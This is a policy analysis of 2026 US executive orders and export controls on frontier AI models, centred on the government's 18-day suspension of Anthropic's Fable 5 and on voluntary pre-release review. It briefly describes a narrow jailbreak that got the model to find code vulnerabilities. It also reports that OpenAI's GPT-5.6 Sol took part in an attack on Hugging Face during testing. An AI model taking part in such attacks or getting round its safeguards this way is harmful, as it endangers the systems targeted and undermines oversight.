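An interim order could make Congress less likely to act. Members can point to an existing rule, and companies that can accept the order have less reason to ask for a statute. But an order can also create offices and procedures that Congress later writes into law. *Persistent unilateral action*, a formal model of interest groups, supports the view that an order can make legislation more likely. In the model, a weak group may need a sympathetic president to act first, because the new policy starts a process that softens the opposition.

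Political scientists have often found that presidents sign fewer executive orders when the other party controls Congress, although they would be expected to sign more if orders were simply substitutes for laws. Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019), an article on Thrower's work, describes this puzzle. In Grossmann's *Do presidents have the power to act alone*, John Rogowski explains that he and Aaron Kaufman found more unilateral action under divided government once they also counted tools other than executive orders. The number of Trump's executive orders in 2027 may therefore be a misleading sign of how far he is bypassing a Democratic Congress.

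The best AI example of an executive order that led to a law comes from Trump's first term. In February 2019 he signed Executive Order 13859, which required agencies to prioritise AI research, share government data and help develop technical standards. Less than two years later, the National AI Initiative Act became law as part of the defence bill that Congress passed over his veto. The Act gave the national AI programme a permanent legal basis and a White House office, and authorised research funding.

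The order probably helped by giving both parties a programme to build on, but members already favoured AI research and might have passed a similar law anyway. Congress also acted before there was proof that the order worked, since Stanford's discouraging findings did not appear until 2022. Above all, the act placed no safety duties on AI developers.

The limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which Congress wrote into statute last December, are better evidence that an order can prepare the way for binding rules. Companies had to obey these limits. But both parties already supported restrictions on China, and the Treasury had spent two years working out how to administer them.

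Efforts to establish the AI Safety Institute in law have been less successful. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a legal basis. The House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would have created a similar centre. In October, technology companies and advocacy groups urged Congress to act by the end of the year. Both bills lapsed on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump revoked Biden's order.

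The companies' request is evidence that an order does not remove the pressure for a statute. They were already working with the institute and still wanted Congress to make it permanent. The AI Security and Innovation Act would now make CAISI permanent, three years after Commerce founded the institute.

It is harder to test whether Biden's order delayed Congress in imposing duties on developers themselves. If the order had relieved pressure on Congress to act, its repeal should have restored that pressure. Instead, the House voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. This is weak evidence, because the election that led to the repeal also left Republicans in control of both chambers. Members who opposed regulation in 2025 would probably have done so even if Biden had never signed an order.

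Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws has not led to a federal statute either, although it called for one. Frazier wanted Congress to act regardless of how the administration carried out the order, and to have CAISI or another body commission reports on AI projects that could inform its rules.

Across these cases, Congress was most willing to codify an order when both parties already agreed on its purpose. They agreed on the orders on research and on investment in China, but not on imposing duties on American frontier developers. Biden's order influenced California and New York more than it influenced Congress, and both states adopted its compute threshold.

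Congress could still use the unfinished reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024. It already contains definitions, deadlines and an estimate of the cost to companies. A sponsor could turn it into a short bill in January and replace its reliance on the DPA with permanent authority to collect the reports. Commerce should first publish how many companies answered its 2024 survey and which questions produced useful information, so that Congress does not copy the questions that failed.

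## Voluntary review and export controls in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration tried both voluntary review and mandatory licensing to control frontier models. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine powerful models before release and ruled out making the review a licensing requirement. Ten days later, his commerce secretary used export law to require a licence for two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all customers worldwide.

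### The review in Executive Order 14409

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review. Under the text in the Federal Register, it works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
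3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The order allows for government access to a model up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) instead described the 30 days as the period before publication. If the government had the full 30 days and the partners then had a month of their own, the government would see the model two months before the public, but the order does not require that second month. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could also offer the government three days and still comply.

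The NSA director has to consult other officials, including the head of CISA and the president's science adviser, but makes the final decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also objects to the classified benchmark. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer can't check whether the director applied the same threshold to a competitor.

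Breaking Defense argued that developers could not opt out of the NSA's part, because the order directs the agency to maintain its benchmark whether or not any company joins. This is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. But the NSA needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the order gives it no power to demand access.

The clause on licensing limits only its own section. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still require a licence under export law.

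Much of the order deals with cybersecurity rather than model review. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems first. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. It told the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. That may change which cases prosecutors take, but they must still meet the same standard of proof for the same offences, so it would not have resolved the doubt about criminal intent after the Hugging Face attack.

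### From 90 days to 30

The White House had invited AI executives to a signing of the order in late May but abruptly postponed it, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes in the final version, which added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted and cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

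METR's tests take at least one to two weeks. If the NSA's take about as long, 30 days is enough for one full round, and for a second only if the developer fixes any problem quickly. Fourteen days would barely be enough for the first round. A 90-day review would have allowed much more thorough testing, but a developer whose model might lead the market for only a few months would have had a strong reason not to take part. Because the review is voluntary, a shorter one is probably more useful if companies would avoid a longer one.

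### Fable 5 and the events of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and long before the review framework was due. It was a public version of Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from wide release because of its hacking capabilities. Fable 5 came with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

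Anthropic and the administration were already in court over the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk in February and March and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later called the evidence for those actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case is separate from the dispute over Fable 5, but it made Anthropic's supporters more likely to suspect retaliation.

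According to CyberScoop, the new dispute began when Amazon reported a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to bypass its safeguards. Officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", a White House official said in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

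Accounts of the company's answer differ. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted reluctantly (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Officials quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* said that Amodei asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". For officials who thought the danger was immediate, a request for time had the same practical result as a refusal.

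Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the events of Friday, 12 June. Officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government called and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat it did not specify. Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

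The directive covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it removed the models for Americans too.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability.

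Anthropic also distinguished this kind of narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing before the release. Anthropic said that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry, so recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. That argument is hard to rebut if the company described the jailbreak accurately.

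More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. Their opinion deserves weight because many of them defend networks for a living, but they may not have seen the evidence the NSA reviewed.

### The "is informed" letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not publish his directive, but Bloomberg obtained it and printed it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately and without public comment. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

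The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, regulates exports for military-intelligence use in specified countries, including China and Russia. The second, a clause of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who also analysed the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, wrote in Lawfare that the legal framework was "facially plausible" and stronger than the case for calling the company a supply chain risk. The Harvard essay, however, calls the legal backing novel and uncertain.

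The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, so the licence requirement applied to a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian officer. The letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would enable.

Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. For a foreign national inside the United States, the rules count an export only if there is a "release" of technology. A customer of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

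The government's best reply is probably that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes ordinary software's object code, the version a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. This comparison is useful but not conclusive, because a court might find that distillation transfers more of what makes a model valuable.

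The essay also discusses sanctions under emergency economic powers and argues that these are an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has exempted informational materials from those powers.

Export law was also poorly suited to the reported danger. A jailbreak that helps people break into networks is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the directive did not cover American users. It kept the model from them only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign customers. It also barred the company's foreign employees from using the models, although Anthropic might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards.

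R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects more generally that export controls rely on physical chokepoints, where inspectors track goods by serial number, and that software has none. In this case, Anthropic's central control over its models gave the government something close to a chokepoint, but the government would have had none if the company had published the weights.

### Protests, a lawsuit and the lifting of the controls

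Members of Congress reacted with scepticism and caution, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026). On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick 12 questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, who had evaluated the models, whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities, and who could decide to restore access.

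The members asked for a reply by 26 June and offered a classified meeting if necessary. It is unclear whether Lutnick answered. The questions showed how little Congress itself knew about the standard for restricting a model.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction.

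Anthropic did not bring this lawsuit. Its technical staff were meeting officials almost every day, and it had good reason not to sue the department it was negotiating with for the return of its best product. It is unclear how Legion's case ended, but within a week the government had removed the restriction Legion had challenged.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to redeploy Mythos 5 to selected government organisations and wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models entirely, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

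The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* lists several commitments Anthropic made at the end of the dispute. The company would give government partners access before release to models that advance security-sensitive capabilities. It would also share newly discovered jailbreaks quickly, monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

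Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute requires the department to approve an American company's model before Americans can use it. Commerce had used one letter to obtain much the same early access that Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give voluntarily. Lutnick did not explain in his announcement why a risk that was unacceptable on 12 June had become acceptable on 30 June.

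### The limit on GPT-5.6

By the end of June the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. The arrangement resembles the trusted-partner stage of Executive Order 14409, although the agencies had not yet finished the framework. No legal order behind the request appears to be public, and it is unclear what criteria partners had to meet or exactly how long the limit lasted.

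OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's concern. If the request came after 12 June, it also knew what had happened to Anthropic for not withdrawing a model when asked.

Restricting which customers can use a model does not restrict the developer's own use of it. Vetting every outside user would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it while OpenAI was testing the model. A review that covered OpenAI's internal testing might have prevented it.

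### Whether the government was right to act

The administration's best argument is that Congress could not have passed a law in the three days between Fable 5's release and the controls. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, every day of delay would have given attackers more time to use it. Unlike a successful attack on a hospital or power company, the loss of access to the model could be reversed, as it was 18 days later.

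The objection is to how the government acted. It published no criteria, so other developers could not tell whether their models might be treated the same way. Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence. The company had no hearing, and export law exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

Anthropic's statement said that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* described export rules as being stretched to cover a technology they do not fit well.

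Congress could authorise equally fast action, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would. But the bill would have given Anthropic less protection than it might expect, because a provisional order could last 45 days without ordinary court review. An 18-day suspension could begin and end before a judge heard the company's case.

The bill's main benefit in this case would have been its standard, which would have required Lutnick to determine that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The minor flaws that Anthropic described would fall far short of that. The government may have had evidence of something much more serious, but outsiders cannot tell.

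On the public record, the critics have the better case. One source says the government approved Fable 5 and then reversed the approval within days because of a report from another company. Either the government's tests missed something important or officials disagreed about what the results meant. Classified evidence could still justify the decision, and the administration could make that case by publishing a summary that leaves out the technique.

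The episode also made the offer in Executive Order 14409 less attractive to developers. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, but this did not protect the company. The order does not promise that a company that completes the review can release its model without further restrictions. A developer deciding whether to join has to weigh the drawbacks of handing over an unreleased model against a benefit that the government can withdraw abruptly.

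### What became of the framework

The agencies finished the review framework on time, but it was still secret in mid-October. No official list of participating companies or reviewed models appears to be public either, so it is unclear whether the NSA director has designated any covered frontier models.

Anthropic has promised the kind of access the framework is meant to provide, and tied its earlier work with the government to the executive order. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 followed a similar pattern. But both arrangements predate August, so they show that the companies were willing to cooperate, not whether the finished framework works.

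The White House could publish the names of participants and the number of completed reviews without revealing the benchmark. That would at least let Congress see whether the largest developers take part.

### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies wanted to give people "confidence that the technology works in the way we intended", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

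The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, is not among the six signatories. The signatories later agreed to hire a safety auditor by 31 December, the first deadline that outsiders can check. Outsiders can easily confirm the hiring, but they will learn little from it about how much the auditor can examine or what a company will do with a bad result.

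The federal ban on deceptive business practices might make the promises partly enforceable, because the FTC could act against a company that advertised an independent audit and never allowed one. The FTC would need to show that the company made a clear and misleading claim, which gives signatories a reason to keep their commitments vague.

### Executive Order 14434

Trump signed another order on the day of the accord, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in documents other than statutes. The order imposes no duties on developers. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text and describes the aim as improving the public's increasingly negative view of the technology.

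For now, "Super Intelligence" means the same as "artificial intelligence" does in existing federal law, so an email spam filter probably counts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition. Under the order, the adviser submits the proposal to the president, who can keep it private, although Gulf News reported that it would go to Congress. It is unclear whether the adviser met the deadline.

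The proposal has to cover changes to existing laws that mention AI, so its effects could go beyond a change of name. It could also create confusion in other legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence, which usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than people. If Congress adopted the administration's usage, a carelessly drafted ban on super intelligence would also cover spam filters. Sponsors of such bills should define the term in the text rather than rely on another statute's definition.

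### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, so the report is not yet due. The Force will also examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could better use its existing powers to respond.

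The Defense Production Act, the strongest basis for compulsory reports from developers, could lapse on 11 December. If it does, the Force may conclude that a reliable reporting system needs a statute, and Democrats writing such a bill in February could cite that conclusion. Clayton has stressed a different concern, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

The task force itself has no power over companies, but its leaders keep the powers of their agencies. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue a company. The task force could help the government agree on one position before it contacts a developer, which would have been useful in June if officials had approved Fable 5 and then changed their minds.

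### Who has to obey, and what refusal costs

The six measures differ most in what happens to a company that says no.

| Measure | Who has to act | Authority | Consequence for a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Agencies run it; developers may join | President's control of agencies | None in the order |
| Export directive of 12 June | Anthropic | Export Control Reform Act | Threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" |
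| Limit on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None made public | Not stated |
| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | None | Bad publicity; possibly an FTC case if it misled customers |
| Executive Order 14434 | Federal agencies | President's control of agencies | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Its members and their agencies | President's control of agencies | None |

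Only the export directive legally compelled a developer to do anything. It probably also made the voluntary measures harder to refuse, because a company that declines a request now has to consider whether Commerce will send it a similar letter. There is no published rule for when that would happen.

The threat depends on an untested reading of export law, under which using a model over the internet is an export. If a court rejected that reading, Commerce would lose much of its power to restrict hosted models in this way, and developers could refuse its requests at less risk. A developer with enough money and patience could challenge the reading in court the next time Commerce sends such a letter. It would have to accept lost sales while it waited, or settle with the government as Anthropic did.
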